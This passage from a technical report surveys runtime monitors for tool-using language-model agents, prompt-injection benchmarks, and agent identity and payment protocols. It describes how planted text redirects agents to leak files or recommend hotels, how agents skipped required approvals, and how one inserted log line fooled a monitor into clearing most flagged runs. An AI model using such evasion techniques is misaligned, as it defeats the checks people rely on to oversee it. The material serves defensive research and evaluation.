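Untrusted(x) :- OutsideContent(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Secret(x) :- SensitiveFile(x).
Secret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).

Deny(a) :- ExternalEmail(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

An event is untrusted if it brings in outside content or depends on an untrusted event, so the label spreads along chains of events of any length. If the agent had passed its summary to a second agent, which then wrote the email, the email would still have been labeled untrusted. The "secret" label spreads in the same way.

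| Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|
| v3 is untrusted | It brought in outside content |
| v5 is secret | It returned a sensitive file |
| v6 is untrusted | It depends on v3 |
| v6 is secret | It depends on v5 |
| Deny v6 | It is an email to an outsider and has both labels |

The monitor then blocks the email. If a policy yields both "allow" and "deny" for an action, "deny" wins, and if it yields neither, the company's default applies. Evaluating plain Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always ends, and the same facts always give the same verdict.

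FORGE also lets a rule call a language model, which removes that certainty. In another demonstration, a manager's agent asked a personal agent when its owner was free. The personal agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. FORGE refused to deliver it because a judging model found that it gave reasons for the owner's absence. The personal agent then answered with only the times. A judging model could miss a cleverly worded disclosure, and Palumbo and colleagues have not measured how often that happens when someone is trying to deceive it.

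### The denial trace as evidence

When FORGE refuses an action, it sends the agent a message with the reason. In a test like the example above, the reason was that the email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and the message included advice against writing to outside addresses. FORGE's algorithm also specifies a denial trace built from the facts behind the refusal. The paper doesn't show a full trace or test one in an audit, but a trace for v6 would have to contain much the same information as the table of conclusions and grounds.

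Such a trace would be strong evidence of why the email was refused. An auditor could open v3 and v5, check that the document came from outside and that the file was sensitive, and rerun the rules. But like any checkpoint's report, the trace doesn't explain why the agent tried to send the email.

Complaints usually concern actions that the monitor let through. In the customer email case from the start of this report, the recipient complained about a message that had arrived, so there would be no denial trace. The auditor would have to rerun the policy version in force that day on the facts as they stood then, using the saved graph and labels. FORGE saves its graph permanently, and a company using it also needs to keep the labels and old policies.

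### Complete mediation and faithful observation

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never takes effect, provided two conditions hold. The first, complete mediation, is that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect. The second, faithful observation, is that the facts the monitor uses correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities of those involved. The guarantee covers only the policy as written, which may contain mistakes made in translating it from ordinary language.

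To achieve complete mediation, FORGE wraps the functions that run tools in several agent frameworks, along with two common libraries for web requests. A program that opens a network connection another way bypasses the monitor. An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. In one test, planted text led the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, and FORGE could not stop the attack because it did not check final answers.

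Faithful observation fails if, for example, someone has labelled a confidential file as public. It can also fail when one function starts several tasks at once and FORGE does not register all their messages before the monitor decides.

An attacker may also be able to corrupt the facts that a check relies on. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on recorded runs of banking agents. Their rule flagged any transfer to an account that had not appeared in the customer's own records. They then added one line to each flagged run, and their software mistook the line for an entry in those records. This cleared 94% of the flagged runs, and 99% in a similar test with email recipients.

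The researchers fixed the problem by accepting an account only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. The rule then no longer cleared any runs because of the planted line, and it caught as many attacks as before. The weak and repaired versions gave identical results on runs without a planted line, so a company that tests its monitor only on ordinary runs would not find the weakness. The fix would not help against an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

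Some monitors get part of their facts from a language model. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check a set of rules against stated safety conditions before deployment. While the agent runs, a language model supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The proof covers the rules for every combination of facts, but it doesn't guarantee that the facts the model supplies are correct.

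Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing record depends on how the rule uses that fact. If a rule blocks actions without an approval, a missing approval record blocks the action, but if a rule blocks actions labeled "untrusted", a missing label lets the action through. An auditor can call such a case undecidable, but the monitor has to allow or block the action immediately. Requiring positive evidence that an action is allowed is therefore safer when the action is hard to undo.

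### What enforcement prevented, and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in several settings, including MALADE, in which five agents work out whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. The policy required an agent to get approval in its current session before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels, and to act for a user with the right role. Over 15 trials, agents that had the policy only in their instructions made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE, no unauthorised query went through, and the agents still reached the right answer in all 15 trials, five for each of three questions.

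The agents still tried to skip the approval 40 times, and each time FORGE blocked them until they obtained it. However, FORGE's message instructed the agent to keep calling the approval tool until the request was approved. The records therefore show that an approval came before each query, but not that anyone considered whether to grant it.

The next test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under long written policies. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, with and without FORGE. The agents had the written policy in both conditions.

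| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without FORGE | 74.7% | 86.3% |
| Success rate with FORGE | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Tasks that succeeded all four times, without FORGE | 58.0% | 71.9% |
| Tasks that succeeded all four times, with FORGE | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| Attempts in which FORGE refused a call | 68 of 600 | 131 of 1,368 |
| Successful attempts among those with a refusal | 52 | 108 |

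FORGE mostly helped the models that broke the rules more often. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 had at least one call refused on 19 tasks, and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini had calls refused on only two tasks, and its success rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, probably by chance.

These success rates don't measure compliance directly. In 17 of the retail attempts without FORGE, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of those attempts full marks because the final result was right. An auditor who looks only at the final state of the database would miss these violations too.

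Enforcement had much greater drawbacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant text to redirect the agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with attacks, five times each. In the results below, every configuration repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, which alone makes attacks less successful.

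| Added defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with its provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts a harmful call. If attempts that FORGE blocked are not counted as successes, the attack success rate was 0.2% under the provenance policy and 0.3% under the FIDES policy. All the remaining successes were hotel recommendations in final answers.

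The tool filter has a language model choose in advance which tools the task needs. It let through more attacks than FORGE but left the agent more useful, so some companies might reasonably prefer it for low-risk work.

### Information-flow policies

FIDES, an earlier defence, uses an information-flow policy, which controls where data may travel according to labels. A classic policy of this kind, from 1973, forbids people to read documents above their clearance or to write to anyone with a lower clearance. FIDES forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. It also forbids sending confidential content to a destination that isn't cleared for it.

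The customer email case shows the problem with such broad labels. The agent queried an outside service before drafting the email. If the company labels the service's answers as untrusted, the FIDES policy blocks the email even when the recipient and content are correct. If the company trusts the service, the "untrusted" label cannot stop an email in which the agent has confused two customers.

FORGE's provenance policy checks each argument of a call separately rather than the whole context. An email address or account number must come from the user's request or from trusted records. The user must also have requested both the kind of effect, such as a deletion, and the particular target. A request to "delete the largest file" doesn't name the file, so FORGE finds the largest one in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a new listing would show the next-largest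 file as the largest. FORGE therefore refuses a deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing from the run.

With argument checking, the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as it did under the FIDES policy. But the 33.2% score is for the FIDES policy alone, and the full FIDES system also hides some tool results from the model.

CaMeL instead uses a custom interpreter and capabilities, which are permissions attached to data, to keep the program's control flow (the order of its steps) separate from untrusted data (*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, 2026). An instruction planted in that data can then supply a value but cannot add a step. Zhang, Peng and colleagues object that a plan fixed in advance can be too strict when the agent has to find the right target as it works. This would happen if a user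 asked the agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requested.

### Why blocking helps some agents to finish

Agents succeeded after a refusal far more often on τ²-bench than on AgentDojo. On τ²-bench, the agent still succeeded in about 80% of the attempts in which FORGE refused a call. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the provenance policy led to refusals in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of them (24%). GPT-4o, the model used on AgentDojo, is older than the models used on τ²-bench and may have been worse at finding another way to complete the task, but the rules and tasks also differed.

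*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains how a refusal can improve an agent's results. It studies the same airline tasks, where the tools accept any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket that the customer is not allowed to cancel, the tool returns no error, the agent reports success, and the database is wrong. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of observed failures were silent in this way.

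Reddy and colleagues added four checks, or gates, which read the database before a call and refuse the call if it breaks a particular rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. FORGE achieved a similar gain with the same model on these tasks.

In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. Instructions alone would probably not have helped, because the agent already had the rule but accepted the customer's false information. The gate used the booking record rather than the customer's account.

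The gate for cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while a gate for baggage blocked 42, only two of them correctly. Both gates always returned the same result for the same input, so consistency is not evidence that a company has written a rule correctly. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates with these tasks in mind and did not test them on new ones.

The benefit disappeared when the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The drop could be chance, and most of it came from a programming error in a gate. This fits FORGE's small gain in retail.

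Enforcement therefore helps the agent complete its task when breaking the rule would spoil the result, the tool itself would not have rejected the action, and the agent has a permitted alternative. Those conditions often hold for airline bookings, where the rule concerns definite facts such as the fare and the date. AgentDojo's ordinary tasks contain no attack to stop, so a refusal has little benefit and may block an action the user wanted. The monitor has to infer from the origin of the data whether the user wanted the action, and legitimate work often uses data from outside. For example, to pay an emailed invoice, the agent must act on an account number that a stranger supplied.

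### Commands with hidden effects

A call to cancel a booking names its effect, but many coding agents run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A command that starts a script does not reveal which files the script will open or where it will send them. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running each command in isolation before deciding whether to allow it:

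1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files stay unchanged, and holds back outgoing network requests.
2. It traces the program's requests to the operating system and infers from them which files the program read, copied or tried to upload.
3. It compares these effects with the policy and with the labels on the files.
4. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

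Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two commands are identical, because copying the inventory gave the report the inventory's label.

Tether cannot track what a program does with data in memory, so it treats anything the program writes as if it may contain anything the program has already read. This avoids missing a flow of data but causes false alarms. For instance, a search through the whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it.

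Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of their policy with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One is that a run that starts without secret data never brings any into the agent's context, however long it lasts. The proofs concern the effects that Tether infers, so they hold in practice only if it infers them correctly. When the researchers tested an early version with an attacking agent, 40% of the attacks succeeded because of gaps in the tracing, but none succeeded after the gaps were repaired.

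On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs, or 4.7%. Sistla and colleagues compared it with Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review each command in Anthropic's coding tool. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks, with false alarms on 9.7% of ordinary runs. When it also had the text of Tether's policy, it caught 89.2%, with false alarms on 3.5%.

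The perfect score covers only runs the researchers could replay and whose effects Tether can model. They left out runs that used databases or background processes, although Tether can block these altogether. They also left out attacks that depend on meaning, such as harmful code added to a file the agent was allowed to edit. The researchers refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may do less well on other runs.

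Even a low rate of false alarms creates work when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones. Some of these blocks would still be useful, because 50 of the 74 false alarms were for unrequested edits to protected files.

### What the monitor needs on record

Kekatos and colleagues looked at how much history existing records contain by replaying runs published by several benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks rules about the order and timing of events. Their five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deletions, payments and sending data outside.

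On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). The user in AgentDojo gives one instruction at the start and sends no further messages, so the runs contained no approvals. The rule "payments need approval" therefore flagged every payment, as a simple list of forbidden words would have done. Nian and colleagues would call such cases undecidable, but MonPoly reported violations because it treated an unrecorded approval as absent.

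The runs also had no timestamps, so the researchers could not use them to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old". They wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly can apply such rules.

More detailed records made the rules more precise. In the banking runs, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of ordinary runs. When the rule could also use the recipient's account and the customer's earlier transactions, it caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of ordinary runs. The rule language made no difference to the general rules, because the records lacked the facts that a more expressive language could have used.

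The problem lies partly in how people and agents interact. τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark, requires agents to propose changes and wait for the customer's answer. The customer gave permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. An approval field in a company's log will stay empty if the agent never has to ask for approval.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the data, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain, which indicates how far to trust the source. The harness has all this information when it makes a call. They only replayed old runs, so their study does not show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

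### Delays, false alarms and failures

Checking a rule usually takes far less time than running a language model. On the airline tasks, with 32 agents working at once, FORGE's monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, or 0.72 milliseconds including the trip to and from the agent's software. Average task time rose by less than 7%.

Refusals add more time because the agent then has to try something else. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 seconds with the provenance policy and 10.18 seconds with the FIDES policy. In the drug-safety system, the average trial time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because agents had to get approval and repeat their queries.

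Aegis, a firewall for tool calls, also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares authors with the Aegis paper, report a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis searches the arguments of each call for signs of danger, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. That rate is per call, whereas Tether's 4.7% is per run. If errors were independent, an agent making 50 harmless calls would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm from Aegis.

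Storing the evidence can take longer than checking the rule. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured a monitor that saves every decision permanently before answering. Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. For one customer organisation, the monitor handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. These figures come from a single laptop, but that rate would serve almost 300 agents that each call a tool every five seconds.

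A company also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. A fail-closed system refuses actions until the monitor works again, and a fail-open system lets them through. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, so a programming error in a gate lets the call proceed. The product that Shaw tested also fails open unless the company changes the setting, although it records that the call ran without a decision. An auditor needs to know which setting was in force, because a fail-open system with a strict policy may still have let a forbidden action through during a fault.

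Shaw tested the fail-closed setting by crashing the database, the monitor and another supporting service in turn, and no call ran without a recorded permission. However, the log can contain a permission for a call that never ran. In a larger set of fault tests, 4,548 decisions reached the agent's side after its two-second deadline, when a fail-closed agent would already have abandoned the call. To confirm that an email was sent, an auditor therefore needs a record from the mail server as well as the monitor's decision to allow it.

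## Carrying policies in protocols between agents and organisations

A company's monitor covers only its own agents. When a hospital's purchasing agent orders gloves from a supplier's sales agent, the hospital's monitor can check the order as it leaves and the supplier's monitor can check it as it arrives, but neither has the other organisation's records, labels or rules. The supplier can't look up whether a hospital employee approved the order, nor can the hospital look up whether the sales agent had permission to offer the price it quoted. Each side has to rely on what comes with the message, which must identify the sender, prove the sender's permission and use terms both sides understand in the same way.

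### Beliefs and commitments

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models could use tools. KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme around 1990, and FIPA-ACL, a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, gave every message a type such as "ask" or "tell". *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) explains that an agent that sends "tell" is trying to change what the receiving agent believes. Under FIPA-ACL's definitions, an agent could inform another agent that a price was $5 only if it believed this itself, wanted the other agent to believe it, and did not think the other agent believed it already. The last condition ruled out repeating an agreed price to close a negotiation.

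Nobody outside the agent can check whether it met such conditions. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) calls these definitions "mentalist" and considers them unsuitable for independently built agents, whose internal representations are hidden. *G2CP* (2026), a proposal for a newer agent protocol, credits the alternative to the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who argued in 1998 that the meaning of a message should lie in what it publicly commits the sender to. Auctions work this way, since a bidder owes the price even if they never intended to pay.

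Researchers often write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, promise). Once the condition holds, the debtor owes the creditor what it promised.

| Message | Meaning as a mental state | Meaning as a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital asks for the price of 200 boxes of gloves | The hospital's agent wants to know the price | None |
| 2. The supplier quotes $5 a box for orders by Friday | The supplier's agent believes the price is $5 and wants the hospital's agent to believe it | C(supplier, hospital, order by Friday, delivery at $5 a box) |
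| 3. The hospital orders 200 boxes on Thursday | The hospital's agent wants the supplier's agent to send the gloves | The condition holds, so the supplier owes delivery at $5 a box, and the hospital owes $1,000 on delivery |
| 4. The supplier delivers and sends an invoice for $1,200 | The supplier's agent believes the hospital owes $1,200 | The invoice breaks the supplier's commitment |

The supplier's agent may have quoted $5 in good faith before its price list changed on Wednesday, or it may never have meant to honour the quote. The four messages are the same in both cases. An auditor who judged message 2 by the sender's beliefs would have to find out which case is true, and if the agent runs on a language model, even its developer may be unable to tell. Judging the exchange by commitments requires only the messages and their dates, which show that the invoice is $200 too high.

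This works only if both companies agreed beforehand that a quote is a binding offer and not an estimate. The sender must also have the authority to make the commitment. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a football referee, who can make something a foul by calling it one, which a player cannot do. The sales agent's quote likewise binds the supplier only if the supplier gave the agent authority to set prices. An auditable message therefore needs proof of that authority as well as a public meaning.

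### What current protocols leave undefined

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for agents that negotiate or hand work to one another. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) objects that both protocols standardise the format of messages but not the meaning of their contents. A program can confirm that a message is a well-formed request to book a flight. But if the request is for "a flexible ticket for next Friday", the receiving agent's language model has to work out which Friday the sender meant and how flexible the ticket should be.

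*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most had mature message transport. Only a few, including A2A, explicitly supported asking for clarification, aligning context or verifying that agents had understood each other. MCP supported none of the three. An agent using A2A can pause a booking to ask what "flexible" means, although the protocol doesn't define the word. An auditor would then need the question and the answer as well as the final booking.

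### The parts of the Spatial Web standard

IEEE 2874-2025, the Spatial Web standard, is intended to cover both meaning and permission. The engineering association IEEE approved it on 28 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It applies to drones, sensors and robots as well as software. Its content is identical to a document supplied by the Spatial Web Foundation, whose writers included several people from VERSES, a company that also develops agents based on active inference.

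IEEE P2874 Working Group's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*, a set of slides, defines the main parts:

- A domain is anything with a lasting identity that can hold rights and credentials. It may be a place, a person, an organisation, an agent, a thing or a concept. A domain authority sets the rules inside a domain.
- The Universal Domain Graph is a distributed record of how all known domains relate to one another, such as which zone lies inside which city.
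- The Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) describes domains and what agents may do in them. Each possible action, called an activity, has preconditions and consequences.
- A credential lets its holder make claims that others can verify, such as "this operator has a flight permit".
- A norm is a rule that binds the members of a group, from a company's policy to a national law.
- A contract is an activity with its blanks filled in, so that it names a particular agent, place and time.
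- The Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) carries requests between computers. Each request is an HSML activity that states the change the sender wants.

In most systems, programmers bury rules and their enforcement in application code, according to *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, a talk on HSML. HSML puts the rules in the graph, next to the facts they refer to. This would let an outside auditor read an organisation's rules without access to its software.

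### A drone asks to enter a restricted space

Suppose a delivery company's drone has to carry blood samples across the restricted zone above a hospital. With these parts, the request could go as follows:

1. The drone's software searches the domain graph along its route and finds the zone. The graph links the zone to the hospital, which governs it, and to the city and country around it.
2. The software retrieves the activity "cross the zone" and reads its preconditions, which include a valid flight permit.
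3. It sends the hospital an HSTP message asking to cross at 10:00 at a height of 40 metres, with the operator's permit attached as a credential.
4. The hospital's software looks up the drone's identifier and obtains a public key, which it uses to check that the message came from that drone. It checks the permit with the key of the authority that issued it.
5. It compares the request with the norms of the hospital, the city and the country. A helicopter is due at 10:00, so it proposes a different time and height.
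6. The drone's software accepts, and the two sides have a contract.

| | Activity | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any drone whose operator has a valid permit | Drone 7 of the delivery company |
| Where | The hospital's restricted zone | The hospital's restricted zone |
| When | Any time without helicopter traffic | 10:15 to 10:20 on 3 March |
| Height | 40 to 100 metres | 60 metres |

The counter-offer in step 5 corresponds to what the IEEE P2874 Working Group calls modulation. A domain authority can approve an activity, refuse it, ask for changes, or create a narrower activity that it will allow. Both sides can state in advance which changes they will require or accept, so software can settle the matter without a person.

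An auditor could later compare the drone's flight path with the contract and find, for example, that the drone crossed at 10:12. The messages would show what the hospital had allowed and based on which permit. But the flight path has to come from sensors, because the contract records only what the two sides agreed.

The rules in step 5 may also conflict. For example, the hospital might permit a crossing while the national aviation authority has closed the airspace. The working group requires the architecture to represent such conflicts and wants it to check norms in the same way as activities. Somebody still has to decide which rule prevails, and the auditor needs a record of that decision.

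### Unfinished specifications and early trials

IEEE 2874-2025 is a reference model that sets out which modules a Spatial Web system must have, the minimum each must do, and requirements for further standards that will define the details. After IEEE approved it, work continued on implementation standards for HSML, HSTP, the domain graph, a framework for developing agents, and architectures for particular fields, with a recommended practice on governance to follow. *Spatial Web Standards Approval*, an announcement by VERSES, which promotes the standards, describes HSML and HSTP themselves as approved standards that enable explainability and governance. It does not distinguish between a standard that calls for a protocol and a specification that two companies could build from separately.

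Much work remained, including on identifiers. The Spatial Web Foundation's *SWIDs and SWID Documents* (2025), at version 0.1, builds on decentralised identifiers, an existing web standard in which holders use a cryptographic key to prove they control an identifier. Every Spatial Web identifier must lead to a document with at least one HSTP address. Registration is optional, and the foundation expects that most identifiers will never appear in a central registry, so an auditor couldn't use a registry to list every drone that might have been in the zone.

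An entity that does register receives a membership credential signed by the domain authority. The sample credential in the draft is valid for more than nine years. It has a place for the member's abilities, which for a drone might include the right to enter a zone, but it gives no example of an ability. Because a credential can last this long, an auditor also has to know whether the issuer had withdrawn it before the flight being audited.

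The closest large trial, Flying Forward 2020, was an EU-funded project on urban drones that predates the standard. *Flying Forward 2020*, a page from Estonia's aviation academy (Lennuakadeemia), lists VERSES among the project's partners. The project demonstrated urgent medicine delivery and hospital surveillance by drone at San Raffaele Hospital in Milan, according to *Drones to transform hospital services* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

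The project's main contribution to auditing was its work on rules. CORDIS's *Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem* reports that researchers converted individual sentences of drone law into machine-readable instructions and built an ontology and a database from them. Operators could search the database before applying for permission to fly. The project tested its frameworks in five "living labs" and produced a working proof of concept for the software that cities would use. The project's final report doesn't mention HSML or HSTP, and the tests it describes checked whether the tools worked and met the rules, not whether an outsider could reconstruct a flight or determine who had authorised it.

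*An introduction to the Spatial Web* (2025) reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has also used the Spatial Web to let digital twins (software models of physical systems) work across different platforms. This is evidence that the shared descriptions can help engineers exchange data. Testing whether they help auditors would require giving outsiders the records of a disputed flight, with and without the contract, and comparing how often they reached the right verdict. No such test appears in the published accounts of these trials.

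### Grants from an authorization server

A company that only wants to prove its agent's permission doesn't need a new architecture for the physical world. It can extend the login systems it already has, many of which use OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012. Suppose M. Reyes, an employee of the hospital, signs in to the hospital's authorization server and allows the purchasing agent to place orders with the supplier. The server records this grant and issues an access token, a signed statement with an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to its order. The supplier, which has agreed to trust the hospital's server, checks the signature and refuses any request outside the token's scope. The contents might look like this:

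```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "sub": "m.reyes",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" },
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796122800
}
```

The token names the issuer, the person behind the request, the agent acting for that person, the system that may accept it, and what the agent may do. It expires at 11:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. If the agent had used Reyes's own password, the supplier's records would show only that Reyes had placed the order. The token is also better evidence of permission than a confirmation logged by the agent's harness, because the harness can't issue such a token.

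The agent may pass the work to a second agent. OAuth's token-exchange standard lets the new token list both agents, one nested inside the other. The standard treats the earlier agents as information only, so the supplier must ignore them when deciding whether to allow the request. An auditor can use the list to trace the delegation, but the last agent can do everything the first one could unless the authorization server narrows the scope at each step.

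*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a fuller arrangement with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. The agent's token describes the system and its limits. The delegation token links the agent to the user and states what the user has allowed. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language limits into structured permissions that people can review. This raises the problem of translation again, because securing a token does not correct an instruction that was misread when it was translated.

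The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has begun work on agent identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Each agent gets a unique identifier and credentials that prove it. Authentication and authorization build on these, and policy and compliance apply to every layer. The document explains how to apply existing standards to agents, without defining a new protocol, and aims to find gaps in those standards. Its contributors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, so the approach has some backing from firms that would have to implement it.

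An IETF working group on the identity of software adopted the document, and in September 2026 a working-group draft replaced the original. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, but the text may still change a great deal, and the IETF may never publish it.

Several people have submitted individual drafts about agents to the IETF, which anyone can do. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement about the agent (the "grant" of the title, in OAuth's narrower sense), and the agent exchanges it for an access token at the authorization server that protects the resource. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, forbids platforms from ever giving an old agent's identifier to a new agent. Otherwise, an auditor who looked up an identifier from last year's log could find the wrong agent.

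*Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) proposes a new standard that combines identity with policy enforcement. *Further considerations on AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Yao, 2025) sets out new OAuth procedures for networks of agents, but the draft has expired. These proposals show what engineers think is missing, but a company that relies on one risks its partners choosing another.

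Even the established tools have spread slowly among agents. IAMDevBox (2026), a blog, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. A static key is a fixed password for a program. If several agents share one, the server's log can't show which of them made a call. The count covers published code and doesn't weight servers by usage, so the share of business traffic that depends on static keys could be quite different.

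### Signed mandates for payments

The hospital's token allows the agent to create orders, whether for gloves or a $50,000 scanner. If a planted instruction leads the agent to order the scanner, the token is still valid and the supplier has no reason to refuse. Permissions for payments need to specify more of what the buyer wanted.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced with a group of payment and technology companies in September 2025, uses signed mandates to carry policies between agents and organisations. In the version announced then, an intent mandate records the user's instructions for a purchase that the agent may complete while the user is away. A cart mandate records the exact items and price for a purchase the user approves in person. A payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

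Suppose Reyes signs an intent mandate for 200 boxes of gloves at no more than $5 a box, to be bought by Friday. On Thursday the agent buys them at $4.80 a box, for $960. If Reyes later disputes the charge, the bank can compare the order with the mandate and see that the quantity, price and date comply. If Reyes were present for the purchase, the seller would first sign the cart, committing itself to supply those goods at that price. The signed cart is a public commitment of the kind Singh proposed, and the signature shows who made it.

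But suppose the gloves are latex and the hospital has patients with latex allergies. The agent has kept to every term of the mandate and still bought the wrong gloves. Reyes may have thought the material too obvious to mention. The mandate shows that the agent followed the recorded limits, so the dispute is now about whether those limits expressed what Reyes wanted. Longer mandates would help only if people read them before signing.

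The documents that an auditor might meet differ a good deal in standing:

| Document | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF | Published standard |
| IEEE 2874-2025 | IEEE | Approved standard that serves as a reference model |
| AIMS | IETF working group | Working-group draft since September 2026 |
| Spatial Web identifiers | Spatial Web Foundation | Version 0.1 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google and partners | Industry specification |
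| Workload Authorization Grant | Carleton | Individual draft |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Cao and Arango Gutierrez | Individual draft |

### Whether agents need a shared vocabulary

A token or a mandate can prove who agreed to a term without settling what the term means. "Delivered" may mean that the supplier has handed the gloves to a courier, or that somebody at the hospital has signed for them. If 20 companies each keep their own definitions and every pair must reconcile them, they need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 translations. With a shared vocabulary, each company translates its terms once, so 20 are enough.

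*G2CP* goes further and has all agents work from one knowledge graph. A message refers to an item in the graph by its identifier, so no agent has to guess which pump or invoice another agent means. Specialised agents follow different kinds of links in the graph but share one vocabulary. This suits a single organisation that owns the graph. Competing companies would first have to agree on who maintains it, and many would not want to put their customer and price data in it.

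Earlier attempts give little reason to expect that organisations will agree on what terms mean. KQML split into dialects, and programs from different makers could not interpret one another's messages. FIPA-ACL messages had a field for naming the ontology in use, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture* observes that this "named the problem without solving it". Two companies can name the same ontology and still apply its terms differently. Singh proposed permitting dialects as long as their definitions are public, so that designers know in advance where two of them differ. The Spatial Web's separate domain authorities could work like this, with a hospital and a supplier each publishing what "delivered" means in its own domain. The two would still have to decide which definition governs their contract, but an auditor could find both.

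*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, describes how agents that use language models can negotiate meaning and clear up ambiguities in ordinary language, so developers don't have to design shared protocols and ontologies. It also describes the older formal languages as machine-readable and verifiable. An auditor would lose these properties if agents used ordinary language instead.

*Liquid Interfaces* builds a protocol on negotiation at run time. Its example is a storm that closes a port. A logistics agent gets only the reply "Route Unavailable" from the old routing system, and a person has to call warehouses and carriers. Under the proposed protocol, the agent would announce that it needs to deliver a container within 200 km of the port, other agents would make offers, and they would clarify terms until they understood each other well enough to proceed. The protocol measures the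 remaining ambiguity as

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

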